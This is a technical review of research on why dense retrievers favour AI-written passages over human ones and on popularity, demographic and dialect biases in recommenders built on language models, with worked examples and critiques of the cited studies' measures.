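When a collection contains both a human-written passage and an AI paraphrase of it, many dense retrievers rank the paraphrase higher. Researchers call this preference source bias. They first attributed it to the backbone, a plausible cause because retrievers and chatbots both start from pre-trained language models. Later work compared retrievers before and after task training, and most of the evidence now suggests that the bias comes from the training data.

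### The original finding

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) started with two collections of human-written text, SciFact (5,183 abstracts of scientific papers) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia passages). They had Llama 2 rewrite every passage in both collections, and ChatGPT rewrite SciFact as well. A rewrite that keeps a passage's meaning answers the same questions, so they could reuse the original's relevance labels for each copy.

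When Dai and colleagues kept the human-written and AI-written versions of passages in separate collections, retrievers did about equally well on both. For example, Contriever ranked the right passage first for 58.2% of the NQ320K questions with the human-written collection and 57.1% with the AI-written one. When they mixed the two versions, retrievers built on pre-trained models tended to rank the AI-written copies higher, and rerankers did so even more strongly.

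Dai and colleagues suggested that AI text has a more focused meaning and is more predictable to a pre-trained model. Other early explanations pointed to the similar architecture and training of retrievers and text generators. Keyword search has no backbone, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that it does not consistently favour either source. This fits the explanation that the bias comes from the backbone, but it also fits the explanation that the bias comes from training on labelled passages, because a keyword formula such as BM25 has not learned from those either.

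### The perplexity explanation

The most detailed case against the backbone comes from Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, the same as if it were choosing at random among ten equally likely tokens. BERT reads the words on both sides of a gap, so researchers calculate perplexity for BERT by hiding tokens and using the probability it gives each hidden one. AI text usually has low perplexity because language models generate text by choosing tokens to which they assign high probability. Wang and colleagues argue that pre-training leaves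 retrievers biased towards predictable text.

In the main experiment, Llama 2 rewrote passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable words. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and a retriever called ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. However, each data point was an average over all the passages rewritten at one temperature. Averaging removes most of the variation between passages, so even a tiny effect on individual passages can produce a correlation close to −1.

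They also offer a mathematical reason for the link. Let *L*ₘ be the loss for predicting hidden words, *L*ᵣ the loss for retrieval and *e* the embeddings of a passage's tokens. In a simplified model, for a passage relevant to the query,

$$\frac{\partial L_r}{\partial e} = K \odot \frac{\partial L_m}{\partial e}$$

where every entry of *K* is positive and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A small change that makes every token more predictable then also raises the passage's relevance score. The proof assumes that fine-tuning leaves the encoder matched to the layer that predicted words in pre-training. This is a large assumption, because whether such links survive fine-tuning is the very thing in dispute.

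To estimate the size of the effect, Wang and colleagues used a statistical method called instrumental variables. They first predicted each passage's perplexity from its source alone, human or AI, and then predicted its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, the method reduces to a simple ratio:

$$\beta = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{R}_{\text{human}}}{\bar{P}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{P}_{\text{human}}}$$

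Here *R* is the relevance score, *P* is perplexity and the bars are averages. AI text has lower perplexity, so β is negative whenever the retriever scores AI text higher, whatever the reason. The estimate measures the effect of perplexity only if rewriting changes nothing else that affects the score. Across six retrievers and three collections, β was negative in 16 of 18 cases and statistically significant in 10. These results mostly restate source bias in different units.

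Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC) subtracts β*P* from each relevance score to penalise low perplexity, with β estimated from 128 training examples. It reduced the preference for AI text in every retriever on the two collections where that preference was large. Search quality usually fell by less than two points on a 100-point scale, but it fell by nearly eight for a BERT retriever searching medical papers. On a collection with little initial bias, CDC produced strong preferences for human text in four of the six retrievers. CDC's success doesn't show that perplexity causes the bias, since penalising any trait that AI text has more of would lower its scores.

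### Retrievers before and after training

Wang and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, tested retrievers that had finished training. William Xion and Wolfgang Nejdl point out, in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, that the four retrievers whose bias they reproduced had also all been trained on MS MARCO, the collection of Bing questions and labelled passages that most retrievers learn from.

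To separate the two causes, Xion and Nejdl compared unsupervised retrievers, trained on raw text or machine-made queries without human relevance labels, with versions of the same retrievers fine-tuned on MS MARCO. They scored each ranking of a mixed collection twice, first counting only the human passages as right answers and then only the AI copies. The bias is the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their average, so it runs from −200 (only AI copies found) to +200 (only human passages found). The formula printed in the paper divides by the sum of the scores instead, which would give half the reported values.

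The table shows the bias in the top-ranked result before and after training on MS MARCO.

| Retriever | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 → −25.5 | +17.7 → −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 → −37.7 | +51.0 → −17.2 |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −11.3 → −75.9 | −95.6 → +7.4 |
| AugTriever (Hybrid All) | +8.4 → −71.4 | −91.3 → −5.3 |

The clearest case is Contriever, which favoured human text on both collections before training and AI text on both afterwards. The SciFact figures alone would be weak evidence, because +19.9 means Contriever put the human passage first for 83 of 300 questions and the AI copy first for 68, a difference that could easily be chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the NQ320K figures, which cover 7,830 questions.

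The results for the other retrievers are less convincing. The retrievers started with very different preferences, and seven of the eight comparisons ended with a preference for AI text. But in three of the eight, training on MS MARCO shifted rankings towards human text, so the shift towards AI text was not consistent, as Xion and Nejdl write it was. Training also made some of the retrievers worse at searching. The two AugTriever models ranked a correct passage, human or AI, first for nearly half of the SciFact questions before training and for fewer than a tenth afterwards. The −75.9 in the table comes from 29 questions, 9 with the human passage first and 20 with the AI passage first. Contriever was the only one of the four that searched better after training. The public version of E5, fully trained on MS MARCO and other data, also searches well and favours AI text (−22.7 and −29.4).

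Results varied with other training data. When Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned the four unsupervised models on NQ320K's human-written passages, all of them came to favour human text on that collection, with Contriever scoring +96.4. When they used AI rewrites of the same passages, Contriever scored −49.7. This reversal is strong evidence that training can determine the direction of the bias, because the starting weights and the meaning of the training text were the same. It may partly reflect familiarity, since some test passages had probably appeared word for word in training. Training on SciFact's human-written text had mixed effects.

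Xion and Nejdl then tested the perplexity explanation on individual pairs of passages. They reattached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever so that perplexity would reflect the retriever's own internal vectors. For each human passage and its AI copy, they checked whether the one with lower perplexity also had the higher relevance score. This was true of close to 50% of pairs, the rate expected by chance, or fewer. For Contriever on SciFact, the rate was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% after.

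The test has a weakness: a layer trained on BERT's vectors may be inaccurate on a retriever's. Wang and colleagues had used the same technique and found that retrievers with lower perplexity generally performed better at search, except for Contriever. Still, if a preference for predictable text caused source bias, some sign of it should have appeared in these pairs.

### How relevance labels can teach a preference for AI text

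Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Data, Not Model*, proposed a mechanism and ran a broader comparison, testing 13 retrievers on 14 datasets, each with human passages and AI rewrites. Their score is the human share of the top five results minus the AI share, with higher positions given more weight. A score of −0.10 means that AI passages take 55% of the weighted places and human passages 45%.

Five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on almost every dataset. Huang and colleagues found no consistent preference among five general-purpose embedding models or three unsupervised retrievers. But one of the general-purpose models, GTE, favoured AI text on 13 of the 14 datasets, and the three groups of retrievers differ in many ways besides their use of relevance labels.

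The better evidence comes from fine-tuning the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO with identical settings. The table gives the average over the 14 datasets.

| Retriever | Before MS MARCO | After MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| E5 (unsupervised version) | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| SimCSE | +0.17 | −0.09 |

The averages are near zero because large, opposite preferences on different datasets cancel out. Before fine-tuning, Contriever scored +0.28 on one dataset and −0.27 on another. Fine-tuning gave all three retrievers a similar preference for AI text, and repeating it with different random seeds barely changed the size of the bias.

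Huang and colleagues attribute retrievers' preference for AI-written text to which passages annotators mark as relevant. These passages often come from the main text of edited pages, such as news articles and encyclopedia entries, while the rest of the collection also includes forum posts, page menus and fragments. In MS MARCO, the relevant passages have lower perplexity than the others and use slightly rarer, more specific words. AI rewrites differ from their human originals in the same two ways. Llama 2's rewrites of MS MARCO passages have an average perplexity of 11.1 under the language model Qwen3, compared with 15.0 for the originals.

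A retriever learns from these differences because its contrastive loss rewards anything that separates the relevant passages from the negatives. Suppose that a passage consists of content *c* and style *a*. Write *p*⁺ for probabilities among relevant passages and *p*⁻ for probabilities among negatives. Apart from a constant for each query, the score that minimises the loss is

$$s^{*}(q,d) = \log\frac{p^{+}(c \mid q)}{p^{-}(c \mid q)} + \log\frac{p^{+}(a \mid q,c)}{p^{-}(a \mid q,c)}$$

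The first term is what a search engine should measure. The second is zero only if, for a given content, each style is equally common among relevant passages and negatives. If 60% of the relevant passages with a certain content are polished, compared with 40% of the negatives with that content, polish adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to a passage's score and its absence subtracts 0.41. A polished passage therefore scores 0.81 higher than an unpolished one with the same content. An AI paraphrase gets this higher score even though the training data contained no AI text.

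The embeddings fit this account. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between the embeddings of relevant passages and negatives, then did the same for AI rewrites and their originals. The two average differences were far closer in direction than random vectors would be. Individual passages follow the average only loosely, and rewriting one Wikipedia passage moved its embedding in the opposite direction.

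Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) provide independent support in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*. They trained simple classifiers on the embeddings from three retrievers and found that the retrievers preferred certain documents regardless of the query. The favoured documents resembled those that annotators had labelled relevant, which tended to be self-contained summaries of mainstream topics. Niche, fragmentary or highly technical documents were harder to find even when they answered the query. The effect was weaker and less consistent in BM25. A retriever that has learned to favour self-contained summaries will probably favour a chatbot's prose too.

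### What counts as style

Perplexity is a poor proxy for whatever the retrievers have learned. Over about 57.6 million query-passage pairs, Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.033 to −0.021 between perplexity and the scores of the five label-trained retrievers, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Most of the variation comes from whether a passage is on topic, so a small bonus for fluency could still decide the order of two passages with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl compared such pairs and found no sign of this bonus. Huang and colleagues treat perplexity and word choice only as examples of the traits involved.

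Length is another possible explanation, since the AI rewrites were shorter than the originals in nearly every dataset and earlier research had found that dense retrievers favour short passages. Huang and colleagues had another model, Qwen2.5, produce rewrites longer than the originals. The average bias of the five label-trained retrievers shrank by 31% to 65%, but all five still favoured AI text overall. Some of that reduction may come from the change of model, because Qwen2.5 writes differently from Llama 2.

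Source bias also isn't limited to retrievers trained on MS MARCO. A retriever trained only on Natural Questions, a set of Google questions answered from Wikipedia, favoured AI text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263. This seems to conflict with Xion and Nejdl's result for NQ320K, a dataset drawn from the same questions. The difference could come from the negatives used in training, or from Xion and Nejdl training and testing on passages from the same collection.

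### Balanced negatives

If the mechanism is right, giving the negatives the same style as the relevant passages should remove most of the bias. Huang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT on MS MARCO, changing only the negatives. In-batch negatives are passages that annotators labelled relevant to other queries, so they are as polished as the relevant passages. Hard negatives are close matches from the wider collection that nobody had labelled relevant. NDCG measures search quality from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages rank near the top.

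| Negatives | Average bias | Search quality (NDCG@5) |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch and hard (the usual mixture) | −0.099 | 0.493 |
| Hard only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| In-batch only | −0.024 | 0.475 |
| Hard, but chosen from passages relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.478 |

In-batch negatives are both more polished and easier to tell apart from the right answer, so either property might have reduced the bias. In the last row, the negatives are close matches chosen from the labelled passages, which makes them polished but still hard, and the bias stays low. The source of the negatives therefore explains the result better than their difficulty does.

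The change from −0.099 to −0.024 overstates the improvement. The retriever trained on in-batch negatives favoured human text on some datasets and AI text on others, and these preferences partly cancel out in the average. The average size of the bias, regardless of direction, fell by only about half. The loss of search quality was also uneven. NDCG@5 dropped from 0.706 to 0.640 on one set of web queries but rose slightly on several other datasets.

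### Removing one direction from the embeddings

The second remedy needs no retraining. Huang and colleagues averaged the differences between the embeddings of AI rewrites and their human originals to get a single direction, then removed that direction from every passage embedding, as SentDebias does for gender. To check whether the direction also applies to new text, they estimated it from all the datasets except the one being tested.

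The average bias fell in all five label-trained retrievers, to 13% of its original size in ANCE, 39% in RetroMAE, 53% in coCondenser, 62% in TAS-B and 68% in DRAGON. ANCE's figure is again lowered by biases of opposite sign cancelling in the average, and without that cancellation 39% remains. In a direct comparison on five datasets, this method left 51% of the original bias on average, while Wang and colleagues' perplexity correction left 65%. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests with passages written by Qwen3.

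It seems to lower search quality only slightly. Huang and colleagues measured this for an earlier variant, which estimated the direction from the test collection itself, and average NDCG@5 fell by no more than 0.003. That variant removed less bias from most of the retrievers, so the later one could lower search quality slightly more.

Removing a single direction probably can't eliminate the bias, because rewriting does not change every passage's embedding in the same way. Removing the direction also shows less about the cause than the experiment with negatives does, because it would reduce the bias whether the retriever had learned the direction from MS MARCO or inherited it from BERT.

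### What remains of the backbone explanation

The unsupervised retrievers had strong preferences before they saw any relevance labels, and SimCSE favoured human text on 13 of 14 datasets. These preferences are more likely to come from the unsupervised training than from the backbone, because SimCSE, Contriever and AugTriever all start from BERT and differ in that training. The definition of inherited bias requires comparing retrievers trained in the same way from different backbones, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Xion and Nejdl did this.

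Pre-training may still be necessary for source bias, even if it doesn't determine the direction of the bias. A retriever can learn to favour polished writing only if it can distinguish it from clumsy writing, and much of that ability probably comes from its backbone. Training a retriever on MS MARCO from random weights would test this, and Steed and colleagues ran a similar test on classifiers. A better backbone might even help the retriever learn the annotators' preferences more precisely.

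One dataset also fits the training account poorly. On TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers, the retriever trained on in-batch negatives still scored −0.182, and two of the three unsupervised retrievers already favoured AI text. Some of this bias evidently does not come from the style of the negatives. It may partly come from passage length, since rewriting shortened these passages by 16%, more than in most of the datasets.

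The largest gap in the evidence concerns newer models. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes how retrievers built on large text-generating models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen are replacing those built on BERT, but all the before-and-after comparisons of source bias covered here used small BERT-type encoders. The paper did not measure source bias. It found that the newer retrievers handle misspelled queries better but still struggle when synonyms replace a query's words. An AI rewrite is largely a change of wording, so there is no reason to assume that these retrievers will be unaffected by it.

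A preference inherited from the backbone is more plausible in retrievers built on generative models such as Llama than in those built on BERT. BERT learned to fill in missing words and does not write passages, whereas a Llama-based retriever starts from weights that can generate the kind of text it has to rank. If Llama-based and Qwen-based retrievers were trained identically on the same labelled passages, and each favoured rewrites by its own backbone, the backbone would be the likely cause.

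## Bias in recommenders built on language models

A search engine has a query, but a recommender often has only a record of the user's past activity. A conventional recommender learns from such records alone. One for films, for example, stores each film as an ID number and learns an embedding for it from who watched the film and what else they watched. It can learn that people who watched film 1,207 tend to watch film 388 without any information about what either film is.

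A language-model backbone gives a recommender knowledge of the items from pre-training text such as reviews and plot summaries, so it can recognise *Airplane!* as a comedy even if nobody on the platform has watched it. This helps with cold starts, when an item or user is new. But the same text links kinds of people with kinds of items, such as women with romances and men with action films. These associations can affect a user's first visit, whereas a conventional recommender, which can learn similar patterns from clicks, needs some of the user's history before it can apply them.

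Researchers look for the effects of inherited bias on both items and users. Item-side fairness means that items and their providers get fair exposure, and user-side fairness means that the system serves different groups of users equally well.

### Which films and games gained exposure

In *Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2024) compared BIGRec, a language model fine-tuned from LLaMA (the first of Meta's Llama models), with SASRec, a conventional recommender that learns from sequences of item numbers. They used two public datasets, MovieLens 1M (about a million film ratings) and Steam (nearly 8 million reviews of video games).

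BIGRec takes the titles in a user's history and generates the title of a likely next item. That title may not exist in the catalogue, so the system ranks every catalogue item by how close its embedding is to that of the generated title. More than 99% of the generated titles did exist, so the top recommendation is almost always the language model's output. The rest of the list is items with similar embeddings.

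For a group of items *G*, let GH be its share of the items in users' histories and GP its share of the recommendations. The group's unfairness, and the average over all groups, are

$$\text{GU}(G) = \text{GP}(G) - \text{GH}(G), \qquad \text{MGU} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G} |\text{GU}(G)|$$

If horror films make up 5% of the histories and 8% of the recommendations, their GU is +3 percentage points. Because the measure takes past behaviour as the standard, a system that gave obscure games a larger share of recommendations than they had in players' histories would count as unfair.

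Jiang and colleagues split the items into five equal groups by popularity and measured unfairness as the gap between each group's share of recommendations and its share of the histories. For the top recommendation on MovieLens, the average gap was 10.4 points for BIGRec and 2.4 for SASRec. On Steam, it was 4.1 for BIGRec and 1.7 for SASRec. In both datasets, BIGRec recommended the most popular group more than its share of the histories and the other four groups less. Since the gains and losses cancel out, the most popular group on MovieLens got about 26 points more than its share.

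The results were different for longer lists. Over the top 20 recommendations, BIGRec was fairer than SASRec on MovieLens (1.3 points compared with 2.8) but much less fair on Steam (9.0 compared with 1.6), where the most popular games were now under-recommended. Jiang and colleagues attribute both changes to the step that matches the titles the model generates to the catalogue, which ignores popularity and so brings in many obscure items. Users' histories are more concentrated on popular items on Steam than on MovieLens, so a list that ignores popularity differs more from them.

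The differences between genres were smaller, though BIGRec was still less fair than SASRec in most comparisons. Genres common in the histories mostly gained and rare ones mostly lost, but some rare genres also gained, which the imbalance in the training data does not easily explain.

### Separating users' histories from prior associations

To find out whether pre-training played a part, Jiang and colleagues removed five genres, including comedy and crime, from the MovieLens training data and retrained the model. It still occasionally recommended films from those genres. After training without comedies, it wrote "Airplane! (1980)" and "Mighty Ducks, The (1992)", a form of the title that does not appear in the dataset, so this knowledge can only have come from pre-training.

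The test shows that what LLaMA learned in pre-training affects the recommendations, but not how much of the unfairness comes from there, because the deleted genres appeared only rarely. The comparison with SASRec cannot measure this share either, since the two systems differ in architecture, input and ranking method. Jiang and colleagues used only one language model. Fine-tuning a second one on the same histories would show whether different genres gain. They acknowledge that the influence of pre-training is hard to quantify.

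### Reweighting and reranking

Their method, IFairLRS, has two parts that can work separately. Reweighting acts during fine-tuning. Each training example consists of a history and a target, the item that the user chose next. Every group gets the weight

$$W_G = \frac{\text{GH}_{\text{histories}}(G)}{\text{GH}_{\text{targets}}(G)}$$

If action films make up 30% of the histories but 40% of the targets, an example whose target is an action film gets a weight of 0.75 instead of 1.

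Reranking acts on the finished list. It measures how over-recommended each group is on held-out data, scales the result to a penalty *Û* between −1 and 1, and changes each item's distance *D* from the written title to

$$\tilde{D} = \frac{D}{(1-\hat{U})^{\alpha}}$$

An item from an over-recommended group moves further away and drops down the list. With *Û* = 0.5 and α = 0.1, its distance grows by 7%.

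The table gives the average unfairness in percentage points, with SASRec for comparison.

| Groups, dataset and list length | SASRec | BIGRec | Reweighted | Reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, MovieLens, top 1 | 2.38 | 10.44 | 9.90 | 10.74 |
| Popularity, MovieLens, top 20 | 2.79 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| Popularity, Steam, top 1 | 1.73 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 4.17 |
| Popularity, Steam, top 20 | 1.57 | 9.00 | 9.59 | 3.77 |
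| Genre, MovieLens, top 1 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Genre, MovieLens, top 20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Genre, Steam, top 1 | 1.22 | 1.58 | 1.38 | 1.84 |
| Genre, Steam, top 20 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Reweighting helped with the top recommendation, and reranking helped with long lists. Reranking made the top recommendation slightly worse because its penalty gives most weight to long lists. On Steam, popular games were over-recommended at the top and under-recommended further down, so the penalty promoted them throughout the list.

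Neither part reduced accuracy much. On MovieLens, BIGRec put the user's actual next film in its top five 3.45% of the time, and that figure changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the corrected system was still usually less fair than SASRec, and its largest problem, the excess of popular films in first place on MovieLens, hardly changed. One reason may be that the weights come entirely from the click data. They correct a mismatch between histories and targets, but contain no information about LLaMA's existing biases.

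### Popularity bias before and after fine-tuning

Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) found in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* that a prompted language model had less popularity bias than conventional recommenders on a film task, even without instructions to avoid popular titles. Language models might have been expected to favour famous items, since the web discusses those most.

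They count popularity as bias only where it exceeds the user's own taste. Someone who mostly watches blockbusters should get blockbusters. A common measure along these lines compares the average popularity of the recommended items, AP(*r*), with that of the items the user chose before, AP(*u*):

$$\Delta\text{AP} = \frac{\text{AP}(r) - \text{AP}(u)}{\text{AP}(u)}$$

A few items account for most of the activity, so one hit can dominate the average. Suppose a user's films have 100, 200 and 300 ratings, an average of 200. Three recommendations with 150, 250 and 50,000 ratings average 16,800, and the measure is 83. Without the blockbuster, it is zero. If popularity is skewed enough, the average never converges, however much data researchers collect. Lichtenberg and colleagues therefore designed a stable measure that treats too much and too little popularity alike, and the prompted model did better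 on it.

Netflix's engineers, however, reported that off-the-shelf language models over-recommend globally popular titles. Both findings could be true, because a language model could over-recommend famous films and still do so less than conventional recommenders, which have a strong popularity bias. Conventional recommenders learn from clicks, popular items get the most clicks, and recommending them brings in more clicks. Lichtenberg and colleagues tested films, which the web covers unusually well, and noted that prompted models were arguably less accurate than the best conventional systems. Low popularity bias does not by itself show that a recommender is good, since one that picked films at random would also have little.

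*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, found that off-the-shelf language models often have weaker popularity bias than conventional recommenders, but that fine-tuning them on recommendation data increases it. Other biases are present without fine-tuning. The review cites studies in which prompted models favoured well-known news providers and newer items.

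Fine-tuning increases popularity bias because it raises the probability of the items that appear as targets, and popular items appear most often. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), the model easily overfits to these items. The increase is therefore an induced bias. Fine-tuning would also explain why BIGRec ranks popular films first too often, though Jiang and colleagues did not test LLaMA before fine-tuning.

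Fine-tuning can also make a recommender depend less on the user's history. *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?* (2025) measured how much a model's output depended on that history and how much on the task description, which is the same in every prompt. Before fine-tuning, the two mattered about equally. Afterwards, the task description mattered 4.69 times as much as the history on a dataset of toys and 6.58 times as much on one of clothing. The fine-tuned models over-recommended items whose words were closely related to the task description. A shop that tuned its model with the instruction "recommend a toy" might therefore promote products with "toy" in their names, whatever the customer had bought before.

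The way a system scores titles can add a further bias, separate from any in the probabilities the backbone assigns to items. Some systems score a title by the average log probability of its tokens, so that long titles are not at a disadvantage. For example, a one-token title with a probability of 0.2 scores log 0.2 = −1.61. A four-token title whose first token has a probability of 0.05 and whose other three are certain scores (log 0.05)/4 = −0.75, so it ranks higher despite being only a quarter as probable. Wang, Cui and colleagues call this amplification bias.

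### Counterfactual prompts

Researchers usually look for user-side bias with a counterfactual test, which changes one attribute in the input and checks whether the output changes. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of these tests called FaiRLLM and applied it to ChatGPT, using prompts without any task training.

In the neutral prompt, a fan of a named singer or film director asks for 20 titles. The other prompts differ only by one added descriptor, such as "female" or "African". The researchers used 500 singers, 500 directors and eight attributes, including gender, race, religion and country. They set the temperature to zero to keep random variation from affecting the lists.

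They compared each list with the neutral one by Jaccard similarity, the number of titles that two lists share divided by the number of different titles in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose that a system returns these five films for the neutral prompt and for the same prompt with the word "woman" added.

| Rank | Neutral prompt | With "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heat | Amélie |
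| 2 | Alien | Notting Hill |
| 3 | Amélie | Up |
| 4 | Casablanca | Clueless |
| 5 | Up | Casablanca |

The lists share three films and contain seven different ones, so the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Averaging over all the singers or directors gives a similarity *S̄*(*a*) for each group *a*. FaiRLLM then reports how far these averages differ across the groups in a set 𝒜, such as all the countries tested:

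$$\text{SNSR} = \max_{a}\bar{S}(a) - \min_{a}\bar{S}(a), \qquad \text{SNSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a}\Big(\bar{S}(a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'}\bar{S}(a')\Big)^{2}}$$

SNSR is the range. Zhang and colleagues call SNSV a variance, but the formula is a standard deviation. Higher values count as less fair.

The comparison with a neutral list makes sense because many people do not mention their race or religion when they ask for a film. If adding "African" to the request changes the list a lot and adding "American" barely changes it, the default list probably suits American users better than African users.

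For films, the similarity ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across countries, a range of 0.19. In a list of 20, that is roughly the difference between sharing 11 titles with the neutral list and sharing 14 or 15. The range was 0.17 for race and 0.09 for gender. Differences in music were smaller, with a range of 0.055 for religion, the largest, and 0.018 for gender. Among continents, "African" was the descriptor that put users at a disadvantage, and it remained further from neutral than "American" when the researchers wrote the prompts in Chinese. (They also used two measures that take rank into account, but the published values for one of them, SERP*, are far lower than its printed formula allows.)

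A system can treat groups differently even when their lists are equally similar to the neutral one. Suppose that adding "man" to the prompt in the example gives *Heat*, *Alien*, *Die Hard*, *Predator* and *Up*. This list also shares three films with the neutral one, so its similarity is 0.43 and the range is zero. The system would be rated perfectly fair even though it removed the thrillers from women's recommendations and the romances from men's.

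### Whether a changed list is a worse one

Deldjoo and Di Noia (2025) object in *CFaiRLLM* that a list that changes with a user's gender or age may reflect real taste. These attributes might help a system that knows little else about the user, in which case the change is personalisation. They propose measuring the benefit to users instead, by comparing the recommendations with what they went on to watch.

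Suppose the woman in the example later watches *Alien* and *Amélie*. The neutral list contained both and the "woman" list only one, so mentioning her gender removed a good recommendation. If she instead watches *Up* and *Notting Hill*, the neutral list contained one and the "woman" list both, so mentioning her gender added a good recommendation. The similarity between the two lists is 0.43 in both cases.

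Deldjoo and Di Noia prompted two of OpenAI's GPT models with profiles of 150 users from MovieLens and 150 from the music service Last.fm. They built each profile from the earlier part of the user's history and checked the recommendations against the later part. They then cut each list of recommendations down to the items the user later chose and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the shortened lists.

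This calculation does not quite measure benefit, because it gives the same result whether the woman in the example loses a recommendation or gains one. The shortened lists are {*Alien*, *Amélie*} and {*Amélie*} when she loses one, and {*Up*} and {*Up*, *Notting Hill*} when she gains one. The similarity is 0.5 in both cases. Counting the successful recommendations would distinguish them.

Deldjoo and Di Noia conclude that ChatGPT-style recommenders look fairer by their measure than by FaiRLLM's. When they built the profiles from each user's top-rated films, the range between men and women fell from 0.064 for the full lists to 0.015 for the shortened ones. But the similarity scores also fell, from between 0.61 and 0.68 to between 0.05 and 0.07, because so few of the recommendations were successful, and scores that low cannot differ by much. As a share of the higher score, the range grew from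 9% to 22%. With profiles of randomly chosen films, the absolute range also rose, from 0.001 to 0.021.

They also report the largest gaps for combinations of age and sex. The fractions in the published scores imply that the MovieLens sample had only seven teenage girls and eight women in the oldest age group, so a single successful recommendation could noticeably change the results for either group. The range across six groups also tends to be wider than the range across two, even if the differences are random.

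The principle is still sound, since users care more about getting good recommendations than about getting the same list as somebody else. Applying it requires a reliable estimate of what people like, and a viewing history is an imperfect one. It contains only films the person came across, often through an earlier recommender. If that recommender had rarely offered women action films, few would appear in their histories, and a stereotyped list would seem to match their taste.

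### Users with no history

Preferences are hardest to estimate for new users. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to pick and rank 20 items from a catalogue of 500 films, songs or universities for a user described by at most one attribute. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a small Llama 3.2, and averaged the results over five runs.

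Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters filled 35.0% of the list with action films when the prompt gave no attribute. The share was 40.5% for "a boy" and 14.8% for "a girl", or about eight films compared with three. It was 32.0% for "a male" and 18.0% for "a female". Unlike a similarity score, these figures show what changed and in which direction.

The largest Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, chose Western films 91.3% of the time for a user with no stated attribute. The share was 94.0% for "an American", 48.0% for "a Chinese" and 22.0% for "a Japanese". Andre and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's default user is Western. The comparison between nationalities supports this interpretation, but the 91.3% alone is weak evidence because the catalogue came from a list of top-rated films and was probably mostly Western. The model also chose Western films 96.0% of the time for "an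 African", which they regard as an anomaly.

Stating a preference reduced the effect. When the prompt described the user as an action film fan, the 12-billion-parameter model's lists became more alike across most attributes. Some of this is expected, since a model that follows the prompt will recommend action films to everyone. Still, the result suggests that asking users about their tastes at sign-up would reduce stereotyping.

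Larger models were not consistently less biased. For films and music, the 4-billion-parameter model's lists changed less than those of the 1-billion and 12-billion models. The smallest model had trouble with the task and sometimes recommended items outside the catalogue, while the Llama model repeated songs. Such errors make any two lists differ, so they raise the measured bias. Comparing two neutral lists from separate runs would show how much the lists change without any descriptor.

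### Dialect and language

A user's dialect can also reveal a background they haven't stated. Dialect lowered retrieval quality in the search experiments described earlier, and Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, found that it changes what prompted models recommend. They wrote 30 restaurant requests in Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English. Each prompt listed the names of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked the model to choose 20. They drew new sets of names 20 times.

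Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters chose 5.9 more Indian restaurants for requests in mixed Hindi and English than for requests in American English, and 3.78 more for requests in Indian English. For the 8-billion version, the differences were 2.54 and 2.09. The larger of two Mistral models chose 3.08 more for Indian English than for American English. However, the test statistic published for the Mistral models is too small to be significant and does not match the *p*-value beside it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters showed no significant difference between dialects. The 20-billion version chose fewer Indian restaurants for the mixed requests than for American English, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

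The shift in the larger Llama model changes more than a quarter of the list. It is less clear whether this harms anyone, because someone who writes partly in Hindi may well be more interested in Indian food than the average customer, and the study had no data on what real users wanted. The shift could also matter to the restaurants, since every extra Indian restaurant displaces an American one.

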